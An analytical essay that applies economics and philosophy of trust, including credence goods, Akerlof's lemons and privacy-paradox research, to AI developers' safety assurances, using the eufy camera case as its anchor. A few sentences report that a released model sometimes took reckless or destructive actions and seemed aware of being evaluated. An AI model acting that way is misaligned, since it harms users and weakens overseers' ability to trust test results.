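# Trusting vendors without checking: what research on privacy and smart devices predicts about AI developers' assurances

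## Trust, reliance, assurance and verification

People who use connected devices and AI systems depend on properties they cannot see, such as whether a camera encrypts its video or whether a company deletes data as promised. Most of what they know about these properties comes from the seller. *User Perceptions of Smart Home IoT Privacy* (Zheng, Apthorpe and colleagues, 2018), based on interviews with a small group of smart home owners, found that they trusted manufacturers without checking. AI developers now make similar statements about the safety of their products, and the device research may help predict, within limits, how people will treat those statements.

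One person has bought a security camera from eufy, a brand of the electronics company Anker. Its marketing promised "end-to-end encryption", meaning that nobody between the camera and the owner's own screen should be able to view the video. Another person has opened a chat with Claude Fable 5, a model that the AI company Anthropic released in June 2026. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Axios that the company had run the model through internal safety evaluations, internal red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) and external adversarial testing (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). The camera owner does not capture the network traffic to see whether it is encrypted, and the chatbot user does not rerun the tests and could not rerun most of them.

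In November 2022 a security researcher published tests that cast doubt on eufy's claims. That disclosure led New York's Attorney General to investigate, according to Hunton's *NY Attorney General Secures $450,000 Settlement Over Eufy Home Security Camera*. Her office announced in *Attorney General James Secures $450,000 from Companies Selling Home Security Cameras* (2025) that the cameras had not always encrypted their streams securely, and that anyone with the right link could watch without logging in. There is no comparable sign that Penn's statement was false, but the camera owner had no such sign about eufy's claims before November 2022 either.

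### The four terms

Both companies gave an assurance, which is a statement by a vendor or developer that its product has a protective property, such as encryption, data deletion or tested safeguards. An assurance can be true or false, and precise or vague.

Verification means checking an assurance against evidence that does not depend on the word of the party that gave it. Someone other than the user can gather that evidence, and it may contradict the assurance, as it did for eufy owners who read the researcher's results. More material from the vendor does not count. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied Fable 5, runs to more than 300 pages. A customer who read all of them would know a great deal about what the company did and found, but Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in-house, and for those the customer has only Anthropic's account.

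External testing complicates this. The model's external testers included METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Their findings are independent evidence for anyone who gets them directly from the testers. But a user who hears from Penn that outsiders tested the model has received another assurance from Penn about someone else's verification.

Trust is the most disputed of the four terms. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that the party will do something important to the person trusting it, whether or not that person can monitor or control it. *Not So Different After All* (Rousseau et al., 1998) reviewed several disciplines and reached a similar definition, an intention to accept vulnerability because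 of positive expectations. Customers who trust a vendor, then, accept vulnerability to it because they expect it to be able and willing to do what it says.

A customer can be confident that a vendor is able to do something and still doubt that it is willing to. For example, *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, an article in the Interconnects newsletter, called Fable 5 the smartest model available to the public, but its writer refused to trust it for work on building AI models because Anthropic had said it would quietly limit the model's help with that work.

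Relying on a product means acting as if it will perform as claimed, whether or not one trusts its maker. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, most philosophers treat trust as reliance plus some extra factor, but they disagree about what that factor is. Annette Baier distinguishes trust from reliance by how people react when things go wrong. Someone who relies on an alarm clock is disappointed when it breaks, but does not feel betrayed, as someone whose trust is broken can. She argues that the person who trusts also counts on the other's goodwill. That is probably too much to expect of a camera company, and critics have pointed out that people trust strangers without presuming goodwill. At the other extreme, some theorists equate trust with judging the risk to be low, which leaves no difference between trust and reliance. The definition above falls between these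 positions because it requires an expectation about what the company is willing to do but does not specify a motive.

People can rely on a company without trusting it. A household with only one broadband provider sends its email and camera footage through that provider even if everyone in the household dislikes it. This kind of reliance is common. The smart home owners whom Zheng and colleagues interviewed all distrusted their internet providers with their data, and Mayer and colleagues list a lack of alternatives among the reasons people cooperate with parties they do not trust. Heavy use of a product is therefore weak evidence that its users trust the company, for chatbots as much as for broadband.

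A patient who looks up a surgeon's record, finds nothing alarming and agrees to the operation has verified something, but she also trusts the surgeon, because she cannot learn from the record what the surgeon will do once she is unconscious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* raises the question of whether a person who monitors someone beyond some threshold of vigilance still trusts them at all. Looking at the record once beforehand surely falls short of any such threshold, though hiring a second surgeon to watch every cut might reach it. Below that threshold, checking and trusting are compatible, so a finding that people trust a company does not by itself show that they have failed to check.

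Trust is also hard to measure because people may never have considered the alternative. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann, whose distinction Mayer and colleagues discuss, called this state confidence rather than trust. For example, a person who leaves home each morning without a weapon has usually not weighed the danger and decided to accept it. Many camera owners may have given encryption just as little thought. When an interviewer asks whether they trust the manufacturer, they may be considering for the first time that it could break its promise, so the question itself partly shapes their answer.

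### Belief, action and truth

A vendor's assurance raises three separate questions: whether the user believes it, whether the user acts on it without checking, and whether it is true. The answer to one can be yes while the answer to another is no. People easily confuse the questions because, in the eufy case, owners believed the assurance, did not check it, and were wrong.

| Case | Believes the assurance? | Acts on it unchecked? | Is it true? |
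|---|---|---|---|
| A eufy owner watching through the web portal before November 2022 | Yes | Yes | No |
| A customer who doubts her only broadband provider's privacy promise, which the provider in fact keeps | No | Yes | Yes |
| A hospital that believes a supplier's security claim, tests it anyway because its rules require a test, and finds it sound | Yes | No | Yes |
| A shopper who disbelieves an honest claim and leaves the camera on the shelf | No | No | Yes |

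Each question also needs its own kind of evidence. An opinion poll can show what people believe. Sales and usage figures show what people do, but they don't separate those who believe the vendor from those who had no other choice. Only an examination of the product or the company can provide evidence of whether the vendor's assurances are true.

Whether an assurance is true is a separate question from whether it was sensible to believe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes justified trust, which rests on good evidence, from well-grounded trust, which is trust in a party that is actually trustworthy. Someone can have the first without the second. A eufy owner who had read good reviews and knew of no complaints may have been reasonable but mistaken. Another buyer, who believed everything printed on any box, might have chosen a camera whose encryption worked as described,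 but would still have had no good evidence for trusting it.

A vendor's assurance can be true for only some uses of a product. Anker denied that its eufy cameras could transmit unencrypted video, but 9to5Mac reported that the company eventually admitted they could produce unencrypted streams for its web portal. Video sent to the phone app was end-to-end encrypted, so the claim was true only for owners who never opened the camera in a browser.

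With AI, the larger gap is usually between what a company tested and what the listener takes the test to mean. In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) suggest asking what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. Their example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions. They accept that a high score shows a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, but not that it shows general reasoning ability. They wrote mainly about claims of capability, but say the method also applies to claims about risk.

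The same point applies to chatbot users. "We tested the model for dangerous behaviour" is true if testing took place, even if the model failed or the tests did not resemble the way people use it. In this instance Anthropic was fairly open about the results. It reported that the model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. The model also showed significant awareness of being under evaluation, which makes its good behaviour in tests harder to interpret. A user who takes "tested" to mean "safe" is drawing a conclusion that the company's own report does not support.

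### How the privacy paradox differs

The privacy paradox is the claimed gap between how concerned people say they are about their privacy and what they do to protect it. The size of the gap, and whether it counts as a paradox, depend on how researchers measure concern and behavior.

The privacy paradox differs from trust without verification, though writers often treat them as the same failing. The paradox is a mismatch between people's concern about privacy and what they do, whereas trust without verification concerns whether they have evidence for what they believe. A man who has never worried about privacy and assumes that his camera is encrypted trusts without verifying, but he has no concern for his behavior to contradict. A woman who is sure that her smart speaker leaks data, hates the thought and keeps it because it is convenient fits the paradox, but she believes no assurance.

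A buyer who worries about privacy and pays extra for a camera with encryption is acting on her concern, but she is also relying on a claim she never checked. Assurances about privacy and safety presumably appeal most to people like her, so a rise in public concern could increase unverified trust.

### Four kinds of AI assurance

The claim that "the model is safe" is too broad to study. AI developers make four kinds of promises, and Anthropic's launch notice for Fable 5 contains all of them.

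Assurances about the handling of users' data most closely resemble the camera maker's promise. Anthropic announced that it would keep all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, would not train new Claude models on it, and would delete it afterwards "in almost all cases". By 2 September 2026, according to TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic*, the company had a different arrangement for enterprise customers, with automated monitoring on the customers' own clouds. Such terms can change quickly, so a user who checked them in June would have had to check again in September.

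A developer may also give assurances about which model is served and how it behaves. Fable 5 hands requests over to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, when they touch on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using one model's answers to train a competitor). Anthropic promised in the launch notice that users "will be informed whenever this occurs." The system card published with the launch described another set of safeguards, aimed at people developing frontier AI models. These would make the model less effective without switching to a different one and, in the words Interconnects quoted, "will not be visible to the user". The system card's changelog records that Anthropic replaced them two days later with a fallback to an Opus model. The promise in the launch notice had been accurate for the topics it listed, but anyone who took it to cover every intervention was wrong, much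 as a eufy owner was wrong to assume that the phone app's encryption also applied to the web portal.

Safeguards against misuse are meant to stop other people from using the model to do harm. Anthropic reported that outsiders in a bug bounty spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards across the board. It added that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Ordinary users have little private reason to look into these safeguards, because the victim of a failure is most likely a stranger, whereas a camera's owner is the victim if its encryption fails.

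The last kind concerns internal testing and governance, meaning how a company examines its models and decides whether to release them. Examples include Penn's statement to Axios and Anthropic's finding that its automated assessment showed a "low" level of misaligned behaviour, such as deception. A governance example is the framework OpenAI (2026) published in May, which explains how its safety and security practices align with legal requirements in California and the European Union. An outsider cannot tell from such a document whether the staff follow it.

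### When a finding about devices carries over

Camera owners and chatbot users both leave vendors' assurances unchecked, but a finding about smart devices applies to AI only if the same cause is present in both cases.

If owners don't check encryption because they lack the equipment and skill, the finding should also apply to AI companies' assurances about data, perhaps more strongly. Even a skilled user can't check from home whether a company really deleted a conversation after 30 days, because the data are on the company's servers.

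If owners instead do not check because they install the device and forget about it, that cause is much weaker for assurances about how a model behaves. A programmer who works with a chatbot all day reads its output constantly and may notice when the answers get worse, even if she cannot say why. The prediction would then fail for this kind of assurance, though it might hold for the others. A study that records only that owners did not check cannot distinguish between the two explanations, so for this comparison, why people do not check matters more than how many do not.

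## Theories of why people rely on claims they do not check

Economists mainly explain unchecked assurances by the time and money a check takes, which is often more than a single buyer could save by checking. Philosophers and psychologists tend to start from trust, which allows people to stop asking whether someone will let them down. Both accounts imply that most camera owners and chatbot users will not check, but they differ on what would change that.

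### What buyers can judge for themselves

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, whose quality buyers can judge before they pay, from experience goods, whose quality they discover in use. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot judge even after use. Most products have some qualities of each kind. Chatbot subscribers can see the price in advance and learn how fluent the answers are by using the product, but they cannot learn from use whether the company deleted their past conversations.

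Repairs are the standard example of a credence good. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006), a survey of the theory, begins with the everyday advice to ask a mechanic for the part he replaced. The old part is evidence that he replaced something, and a customer who knows engines can also see whether it needed replacing. Without that evidence, the mechanic can do too little, do too much, or charge for work he never did. The eufy case resembles the last of these, because buyers knew they wanted encryption and the company advertised it, but some video streams did not have it.

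Sellers may treat people who can check their claims differently from people who can't. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. Physicians may also differ from other patients in their health or their willingness to have surgery, so the gap is at most suggestive evidence of different treatment by sellers.

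The same survey shows that expert sellers have an incentive to behave honestly if their customers are alike, if going to a second expert after the diagnosis would be wasteful, and if either the customer can verify what the seller did or the law makes the seller liable for doing too little. Every earlier model that Dulleck and Kerschbamer reviewed assumed verification or liability in some form. A promise to delete data fits these conditions badly because the customer cannot verify it. A company may be liable for breaking the promise, as New York's settlement over eufy cameras shows, but that liability has no effect until somebody finds the breach.

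### The market for lemons

If buyers cannot see quality, sellers have less reason to provide it. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, explained this with the example of used cars, where the owner knows whether a car is bad (a "lemon") and the buyer does not. Good and bad cars must then sell at the same price, which is too low for the owners of good cars, so those owners don't sell.

In Akerlof's numerical example, no cars are sold, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. The quality of the cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality. If the price is 1, only owners of cars with a quality below 1 will sell, so the average car on offer has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, who will not pay 1 for it. The same thing happens at any other price *p*, because the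 average quality on offer is *p*/2, which is worth only three quarters of *p* to a buyer. Akerlof concluded that the cost of dishonesty includes the honest business it drives out, as well as the money that cheated buyers lose.

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the computer scientist Ross Anderson compared security products to cars whose quality buyers cannot judge. He imagined 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 lemons worth $1,000 each. Buyers who think the odds are even will offer $2,000. At that price only lemons come to market, and once buyers notice, the price drops to $1,000. Anderson thought bad security products so often displaced good ones for the same reason. In a later survey, Anderson and Moore wrote that most users cannot tell good security from bad, so developers get no reward for improving their code.

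Akerlof's lemons theory explains why an honest vendor may go unrewarded, but not why customers believe a dishonest one. His buyers are suspicious. They know roughly how common lemons are and pay less because of it. Someone who bought a eufy camera because the marketing promised end-to-end encryption took the seller's claim at face value. If every car buyer did that, good cars would sell without difficulty, and lemons would sell just as easily at the same price.

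Akerlof also listed institutions that counteract the problem, including guarantees, licences and brand names. A brand name lets customers retaliate against a company that disappointed them by no longer buying from it. But if the product is a credence good, customers may never learn that they have a reason to stop buying.

### A lemons market with testing

This theory applies naturally to privacy policies because visitors to a website cannot see what happens to their data. *Why We Can't Be Bothered to Read Privacy Policies* (Vila, Greenstadt and Molnar, 2003) lets consumers spend effort finding out, an option Akerlof's buyers lacked. In the model, a consumer can test a site, for instance by reading its policy or looking into its reputation, and a test always reveals the truth. The table gives the consumer's payoff first and the site's second.

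| | Site respects privacy | Site sells the data |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer tests | B − T, P − S | −T, 0 |
| Consumer does not test | B, P − S | B − V, P + I |

For the consumer, B is the benefit from dealing with the site, T is the cost of testing and V is the harm from a privacy violation. For the site, P is the profit from the deal, S is the cost of signalling that it protects privacy and I is the income from selling the data.

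No fixed pattern of behaviour is stable. When all sites respect privacy, consumers stop testing because it wastes the cost of testing, T. Once nobody tests, a site earns more by selling the data. As violations spread, testing becomes worthwhile again, sites improve, and the cycle repeats. The two sides balance only when neither gains by switching, which for consumers happens when the share of sites selling data equals T/(V − B). Doubling the cost of testing doubles the share of violators that consumers will tolerate. Vila and colleagues pointed out that companies can influence this cost, for example by writing policies that are hard to understand.

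The evidence offered for this cycle is that abuses drew attention to online privacy in the late 1990s and a 2002 survey then found better practices. This shows at most one turn of the cycle, and regulation or publicity could equally explain the improvement.

The obvious step for a company that does protect privacy is to prove it. In economic theory, this should start a chain reaction called unravelling. The best firm proves its quality, the next best must follow to avoid looking worse, and eventually only the worst stay silent. Cooper, in *Does Privacy Want to Unravel*, finds it puzzling that firms are so hesitant to talk about privacy when the theory gives them strong incentives to. But the incentive exists only if a firm can convey the information both credibly and cheaply. A policy that few people can understand does neither, and an advertisement is cheap but not credible.

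### When a check pays for the user

Even reading a privacy policy takes time, which McDonald and Cranor (2008) treat as a form of payment in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*. Testing a camera's network traffic takes longer and requires some skill.

Let *k* be the cost of a check, *q* the chance that the vendor has broken its promise, *d* the detection probability (the chance that a check reveals a broken promise) and *L* the loss that the user avoids by finding out. Checking pays only if

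*k* < *q* · *d* · *L*.

Suppose a check would cost a user $60, mostly in time. She thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the vendor's promise is broken. The check would catch a broken promise 80 per cent of the time, and finding out would save her $200. The expected gain from checking is 0.05 × 0.8 × $200 = $8. This is less than the cost of the check, so it is reasonable for her not to check, even though the promise may be broken.

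Better detection tools would not change her mind, because even a perfect check would raise the gain only to $10. With the current check, spending the $60 would be worthwhile only if she believed the chance of a broken promise was above 37.5 per cent, or stood to lose more than $1,500. A low rate of checking is therefore poor evidence that people are careless.

The calculation is very different for a group. Suppose a professional examination costs $50,000 and 100,000 users like her can all use the result. At $8 each, the examination is worth $800,000 to them and costs 50 cents per user. Even an examination that caught only one broken promise in twenty would break even. But it is hard to get anyone to pay, since users who contribute nothing can read the published result just as easily. The benefit also depends on users learning the result while they can still act on it.

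*Why Does No One Read Website Privacy Policies* (Cecere, Le Guel and Omrani, 2018) describes the "informed minority" argument from research on contracts, which holds that a few customers who read the fine print may be enough to protect the rest, because they give sellers a reason to improve the terms for everybody. This works only if the seller gives everybody the same terms and the customers who read them would leave over bad ones. A company that can recognise the people testing it and treat them better avoids this pressure.

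The calculation also leaves out harm to other people. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's observation that computer users might happily spend $100 to protect their own machines but are unlikely to spend even $1 to stop them being used to attack someone else. Similarly, an ordinary user's own loss, *L*, from weak safeguards against the misuse of an AI model may be close to zero, so users will check those safeguards far too rarely, even when checking takes little effort.

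### When a vendor keeps its promise

A vendor faces a calculation of its own. Keeping the promise costs *c*, being caught breaking it costs *F* in fines and lost sales, and *i* is the probability that somebody checks. It pays to keep the promise if

*i* · *d* · *F* ≥ *c*.

Suppose keeping a promise costs a vendor $2 million and being caught breaking it costs $10 million. If a check detects a broken promise 80 per cent of the time, the vendor will keep its word as long as the chance of a check is at least 25 per cent, because 0.25 × 0.8 × $10 million = $2 million. If a check detects it only 10 per cent of the time, the chance of a check would have to be 200 per cent, which is impossible. With these costs, no amount of checking is enough once the detection rate falls below 20 per cent, and the only remedies are a better check, a larger penalty or a cheaper way of keeping the promise.

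The size of *F* depends partly on who has the burden of proof. Anderson reports that when a customer disputed a cash-machine withdrawal in the United States, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud, while American banks spent less on security and had much less fraud.

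The value of *d* depends partly on who chooses the examiner, because a vendor that can choose its own can in effect choose a low *d*. Under the Orange Book, an American scheme for evaluating secure computer systems, the government did the evaluations because it was going to rely on the products. Under the later Common Criteria, the vendor pays a commercial laboratory. Anderson argued that this encourages vendors to shop around for the laboratory that will ask the fewest questions, and he found the scheme unsatisfactory in all of the half-dozen or so disputed cases he had worked on.

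For AI developers, *d* may already be low. Miles Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, gives two reasons why their statements are hard to make credible. AI is a general-purpose technology, so the same system can be harmless in one use and harmful in another, and the information needed to check their statements may expose trade secrets, private data or security weaknesses. A company could also choose which model to show its auditors. Brundage proposes rewards for whistleblowers anywhere in the world who report false statements, which would raise the chance of detection without requiring outsiders to enter the company's premises. He also points out that inspectors examine chemical factories while protecting the owners' intellectual property, so these obstacles may be surmountable.

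### What the calculations assume

The most doubtful assumption is that the vendor knows whether it is keeping its promise. In *The Market for Silver Bullets*, Ian Grigg (2008) objects to Anderson's use of the lemons theory because a buyer's ignorance doesn't imply that the seller knows any better. An owner can test whether a burglar alarm beeps, but neither the owner nor the manufacturer can easily test whether it prevents burglaries, because burglars look for whatever the test left out. Grigg quotes the computer scientist Gene Spafford's comparison with a box whose light is supposed to go off in the presence of a unicorn. It is hard to see how anyone could show that such a box works.

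Grigg goes too far in rejecting the lemons theory for security as a whole. A camera maker can find out whether its web portal encrypts video, and an AI company can find out whether it deletes conversations after 30 days. His objection is much stronger for safeguards against misuse. A developer whose testers found no way around a safeguard still can't be sure that none exists, and may sincerely promise more than it can deliver. Penalties can push such a developer to look harder for weaknesses, but they can't make it disclose a flaw it hasn't found, and some promises will fail however often outsiders check. A large penalty for known flaws might even discourage a company from looking.

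The calculations also require promises specific enough to be broken. If a company says only that it takes safety seriously, the claim is so vague that no check can show it to be false, and *d* is close to zero however thorough the check. The calculations also assume that checks never raise false alarms, but a real check sometimes finds fault with an honest vendor. Finally, they assume that users have some idea of *q*, *d* and *L*. Most people have never estimated any of them, so the formula may show that their behaviour is reasonable without describing how they arrived at it.

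### Grounds for trusting a company

Psychologists have studied what people base their trust on when they do not check. According to Mayer and colleagues, people judge a party's trustworthiness on three grounds: whether it is competent in a particular domain (ability), whether they believe it wants to do good to them (benevolence), and whether it adheres to principles they find acceptable (integrity). Some people are also generally more willing to trust than others, and this propensity matters most before they have any information about the party.

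Customers of a technology company see evidence of its ability every day, in a sharp picture or a good answer, but almost no evidence of its integrity. Ability in one area also doesn't guarantee ability in another, so a firm that builds excellent cameras may be poor at encryption. If customers nevertheless treat the ability they see as evidence of integrity and of ability in other areas, their trust in a developer's assurances should rise as its models improve, whether or not it gets better at keeping its promises.

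Mayer and colleagues distinguish trust from cooperation under threat. A person can deal with someone she distrusts if she expects others to punish cheating, because the threat of punishment leaves her with little at risk. Trust matters where such controls are missing, as in their example of self-directed work teams, where it has to replace supervision. The vendor calculation above applies to cases where controls exist. If *i* · *d* · *F* is large enough, customers don't need to judge the company's character. If it is too small, they are safe only if the company has the integrity to keep its promises at a loss.

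The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued that the goal should be well-placed trust rather than more trust. Well-placed trust is given to people and institutions that deserve it and withheld from those that don't. By this standard, a campaign that raised public confidence in AI companies would fail if the companies did not deserve it, and so would one that spread suspicion of honest firms. O'Neill is also among the critics of Baier's view that trust requires goodwill. She observes that a patient may trust a doctor simply for their professionalism.

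### Trust as a way of not asking

C. Thi Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, describes a kind of trust that requires no opinion about anybody's motives. To trust something in this sense is to rely on it without thinking about whether it is reliable. A person crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes relies on the ground at every step, but she does not trust it, because she keeps testing it and worrying about it. She trusts the ground when she walks on a pavement while thinking of other things, and she would feel more than disappointment if it gave way.

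This trust is a disposition, so it comes in degrees and can survive an occasional doubt. People can also place it directly in objects. A climber deciding whether to trust an old rope considers what the rope has been through, not the manufacturer's intentions. Nguyen thinks this is one of at least two forms of trust, and he does not want to replace accounts that focus on other people's motives. But he thinks much of what people call trust in a person or company is partly or mainly the unquestioning kind. Unquestioning trust is broader than trust as defined in the previous section, which requires an expectation about what the other party is able and willing to do. Many camera owners who never thought about encryption would count as trusting the camera in Nguyen's sense without having any view of the company.

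He defends the attitude as reasonable because people have limited minds and face far more questions than they can examine, so they have to stop questioning most of what they depend on. Simion and Willard-Kyle are similarly permissive, but for a different reason. They hold that a person is entitled to trust someone to do something, without any positive evidence, as long as a norm requires it and nothing counts against the trust. Companies are under a norm not to mislead their customers, so a eufy buyer in 2021 would have been entitled to believe the marketing until reading the researcher's tests in November 2022.

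O'Neill's demand that trust go only to those who deserve it is harder to meet, because somebody has to find out who they are, and a person with an unquestioning attitude isn't trying to. One way to reconcile the demand with that attitude is to divide the work. Most people may accept a claim without checking it, as long as someone competent keeps checking and they would hear if it turned out to be false. Whether anyone is checking is then an empirical question, and for many AI assurances it is the most important one.

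### Where trust and calculation conflict

Much of the time, neither the economist's user nor Nguyen's user checks the camera. The unquestioning attitude can even be seen as a sensible way to save effort, because working out whether a check is worthwhile takes effort too. But the two users behave differently when circumstances change.

Suppose that a free app could test a camera's encryption in ten seconds. With *k* near zero, checking is worthwhile for anyone who thinks there is even a slight chance that the vendor broke its promise, so the economist should expect many people to use the app. But people who have stopped asking whether the camera is encrypted have no reason to look for such an app, and most of them would never install it. Similarly, an AI company that publishes the evidence behind its assurances makes checking easier, but this doesn't help users who aren't wondering whether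 the assurances are true.

Bad news should also affect the two kinds of user differently. A typical user who weighs the gain from checking against its cost will raise her estimate of *q* somewhat after one scandal, but her behaviour may not change at all. If *q* rises from 0.05 to 0.15, her gain from checking rises from $8 to $24, still well below the $60 cost. For a user with an unquestioning attitude, the same news can end that attitude. She feels betrayed, begins to question things she never used to think about, and may leave the company even though the odds have hardly changed.

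The theories also disagree about honest vendors. In the economic model, a company breaks its promise whenever that is cheaper, so a customer who knows that nobody can check should expect the promise to be broken. People who believe in the company's integrity will expect it to keep its word even then. If real companies keep many promises that nobody could catch them breaking, the model underestimates vendors' honesty, and customers who trust them are more reasonable than it implies.

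### A model of AI as a credence good

*AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) applies these ideas to AI most directly, using a mathematical model. It addresses the reliability of an AI's answers rather than promises about safety, but reliability is also hard for users to check, since a fluent answer may contain an error they never discover.

In this model, two firms compete for users. Each first chooses to offer either a low-quality or a high-quality model. The high-quality one makes fewer errors, but it is slower, costs more to run and requires a one-off investment. A firm that chooses high quality can then buy certification, such as a third-party audit or a standardised evaluation report. Finally, the firms set their prices. Certification is always truthful, but only some users understand it. A firm can increase their number by buying more certification, at a cost that rises with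 the square of the amount bought.

Users who understand the certificate give the reliable model full credit for its reliability, and the rest give it none. All users notice that it is slow. The average advantage they see in the reliable model is therefore the share of users who understand the certificate multiplied by the value of reliability, minus the value lost to slowness.

An example with invented numbers shows how this affects a firm's incentives. Suppose reliability is worth $10 to each user, slowness costs each user $1, and the extra running cost is $1 per user. A user who switches to the reliable model is then $8 better off after all costs. If 10 per cent of users understand the certificate, the average advantage users see is 0.1 × $10 − $1 = $0, and the firm cannot recover even its extra running cost. The formulas of Zhang and colleagues imply that more than 20 per cent must understand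 the certificate before the firm profits from reliability, even without counting the one-off investment or the price of certification.

The size of the investment determines whether both firms, one or neither offers reliable models. Zhang and colleagues use the term "quality trap" for a range of costs in which neither firm builds the reliable model, although society would be better off if one of them did. Competition doesn't necessarily help, because firms may compete harder on speed and price, which users can see.

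Clearer, standardised certification increases the share of users who can reward a reliable firm, so it achieves little where hardly anyone can understand the results. Liability makes errors expensive for the firm regardless of what users understand. A minimum standard removes the low-quality model. Zhang and colleagues favour this for uses such as medicine, but not for casual drafting, where a fast and cheap tool may be good enough.

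The model applies only partly here because its firms never lie and its users ignore certificates they do not understand, whereas the eufy buyers believed a claim with no certificate behind it. But if users take both firms' word that they are reliable, the reliable firm still earns no premium and so loses its incentive to be reliable. The model also covers a single round of competition and leaves out reputation. Zhang and colleagues defend this by arguing that reputations form slowly when users can't diagnose errors, which is plausible for an obscure factual mistake but less so for code that crashes at once.

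### Five predictions about AI assurances

These theories lead to five predictions that evidence about devices, organisations and AI users can support or undermine.

1. Few individual users will check AI developers' assurances, but more will do so as checking becomes cheaper. If people ignore even a check that takes a few seconds, cost is not the main reason, and Nguyen's account fits better.

2. Most checking will come from organisations with a lot to lose and from bodies that check on behalf of many users. Greater worry among individuals will make only a modest difference. In the worked example, a user who doubles her estimates of both *q* and *L* still gains only $32 from a $60 check.

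3. Belief in an assurance will depend more on what people can readily see, such as a familiar name or an impressive product, than on the quality of the evidence behind it. A certificate will change the choices of those who understand it and leave most others unmoved. A laboratory market for AI systems is one place to look for this effect.

4. Developers will break promises more often where outsiders have little chance of catching them. That means more broken promises about data deletion and internal governance than about behaviour any user can observe. A count of exposed failures cannot settle the matter, because the hardest breaches to detect are missing from it. The test has to compare promises that someone has examined equally thoroughly.

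5. A publicised failure will set off a burst of checking and distrust, which will fade once the company seems reliable again. If users stay distrustful but carry on using the product without checking, then neither low risk nor an unquestioning attitude explains what they do, and resignation becomes the likelier cause.

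## Surveys of privacy concern and behaviour

For two decades, survey researchers have tested whether people who worry more about privacy are more careful online, by asking them how concerned they are and what personal information they give away. The surveys show that a person's general worry is a poor guide to what that person will do. They measured disclosure and self-protection rather than verification, so they bear only indirectly on whether people check a company's promises.

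### Where the paradox came from

Susan Barnes popularised the term "privacy paradox" in 2006, in an article about young people on social networks. She mainly contrasted adults, who worried about invasions of privacy, with teenagers, who gave away personal information, often because they did not realise how public the internet was. This was a paradox only in a loose sense, because the people who worried were not the people who gave away the information. The contrast may also have been wrong. The University of Sydney's *young people are the most likely to take action to protect their privacy on social networking sites* (2014) reported that younger people were more likely than older people to have protected their information on these sites, even after allowing for differences such as education.

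*A longitudinal analysis of the privacy paradox* (Dienlin, Masur and Trepte, 2021) reports that Barnes also listed a discrepancy between attitudes and behaviour among the things she found paradoxical, and that later researchers concentrated on it. In 2007 Norberg, Horne and Horne compared what people said they intended to disclose with what they actually disclosed, and found that people disclosed more than they had planned to. This gap between intention and behaviour can exist even in someone who isn't worried about privacy at all.

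Most later surveys asked whether people who report more concern also disclose less. In his review of this research, *Privacy attitudes and privacy behaviour*, Kokolakis (2017) noted that several studies measured only intentions, although intentions often lead to no protective behaviour.

Some of the best-known figures come from a 2005 survey by Alessandro Acquisti and Jens Grossklags, which the legal scholar Daniel Solove (2021) describes in *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox*. Nearly 90 per cent of respondents said they were moderately or very concerned about privacy. Among those who agreed that individuals should protect their privacy with technology, 62.5 per cent had never used encryption. Among those particularly worried about credit-card fraud and identity theft, only 25.9 per cent used credit alerts. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing what unworried people did. If only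 5 per cent of unworried people used credit alerts, for example, worried people were about five times as likely to use them. A correlation between concern and behaviour is more informative because it compares people who are more worried with people who are less worried.

### The meta-analyses

*Online Privacy Concerns and Privacy Management* (Baruh, Secinti and Cemalcilar, 2017) pooled 166 studies from 34 countries, with 75,269 participants. Concern did not predict whether people used social networks, which fits the privacy paradox. However, people who were more concerned about privacy were less likely to use online services and share information, and more likely to take protective measures.

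The correlation between concern and sharing was −0.13 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.18 to −0.07). A correlation of −1 would mean that sharing fell in a perfectly straight line as concern rose, and 0 would mean that the two had no linear relation. At −0.13, if both measures follow a bell curve, about 54 per cent of the more worried half of people share less than the typical person does, compared with 46 per cent of the less worried half.

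An effect this small is easy to miss. Dienlin, Masur and Trepte calculated that a study needs 762 people for a 95 per cent chance of detecting it, but the median study in the meta-analysis had 300. A researcher with 300 people would miss it nearly four times in ten, and might then report a privacy paradox only because the study had too few respondents.

A 2020 meta-analysis by Yu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that the privacy paradox exists. In their model, concern and perceived risk affect people's intention to disclose information, and intention affects what they disclose. They found no significant direct effect of concern on disclosure.

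Dienlin and Sun (2021), in *Does the privacy paradox exist?*, objected that a statistically non-significant result does not show that an effect is zero. They also found errors in the key comparison. Yu and colleagues had rejected a model with a direct path from concern to disclosure because it seemed to fit the data badly. It scored 0.368 on a measure of misfit, against 0.008 for the model without that path. But the rejected model had enough paths to reproduce the data perfectly, so its misfit could only be zero or undefined. Dienlin and Sun reran both models and got 0 with the direct path and 0.08 without it.

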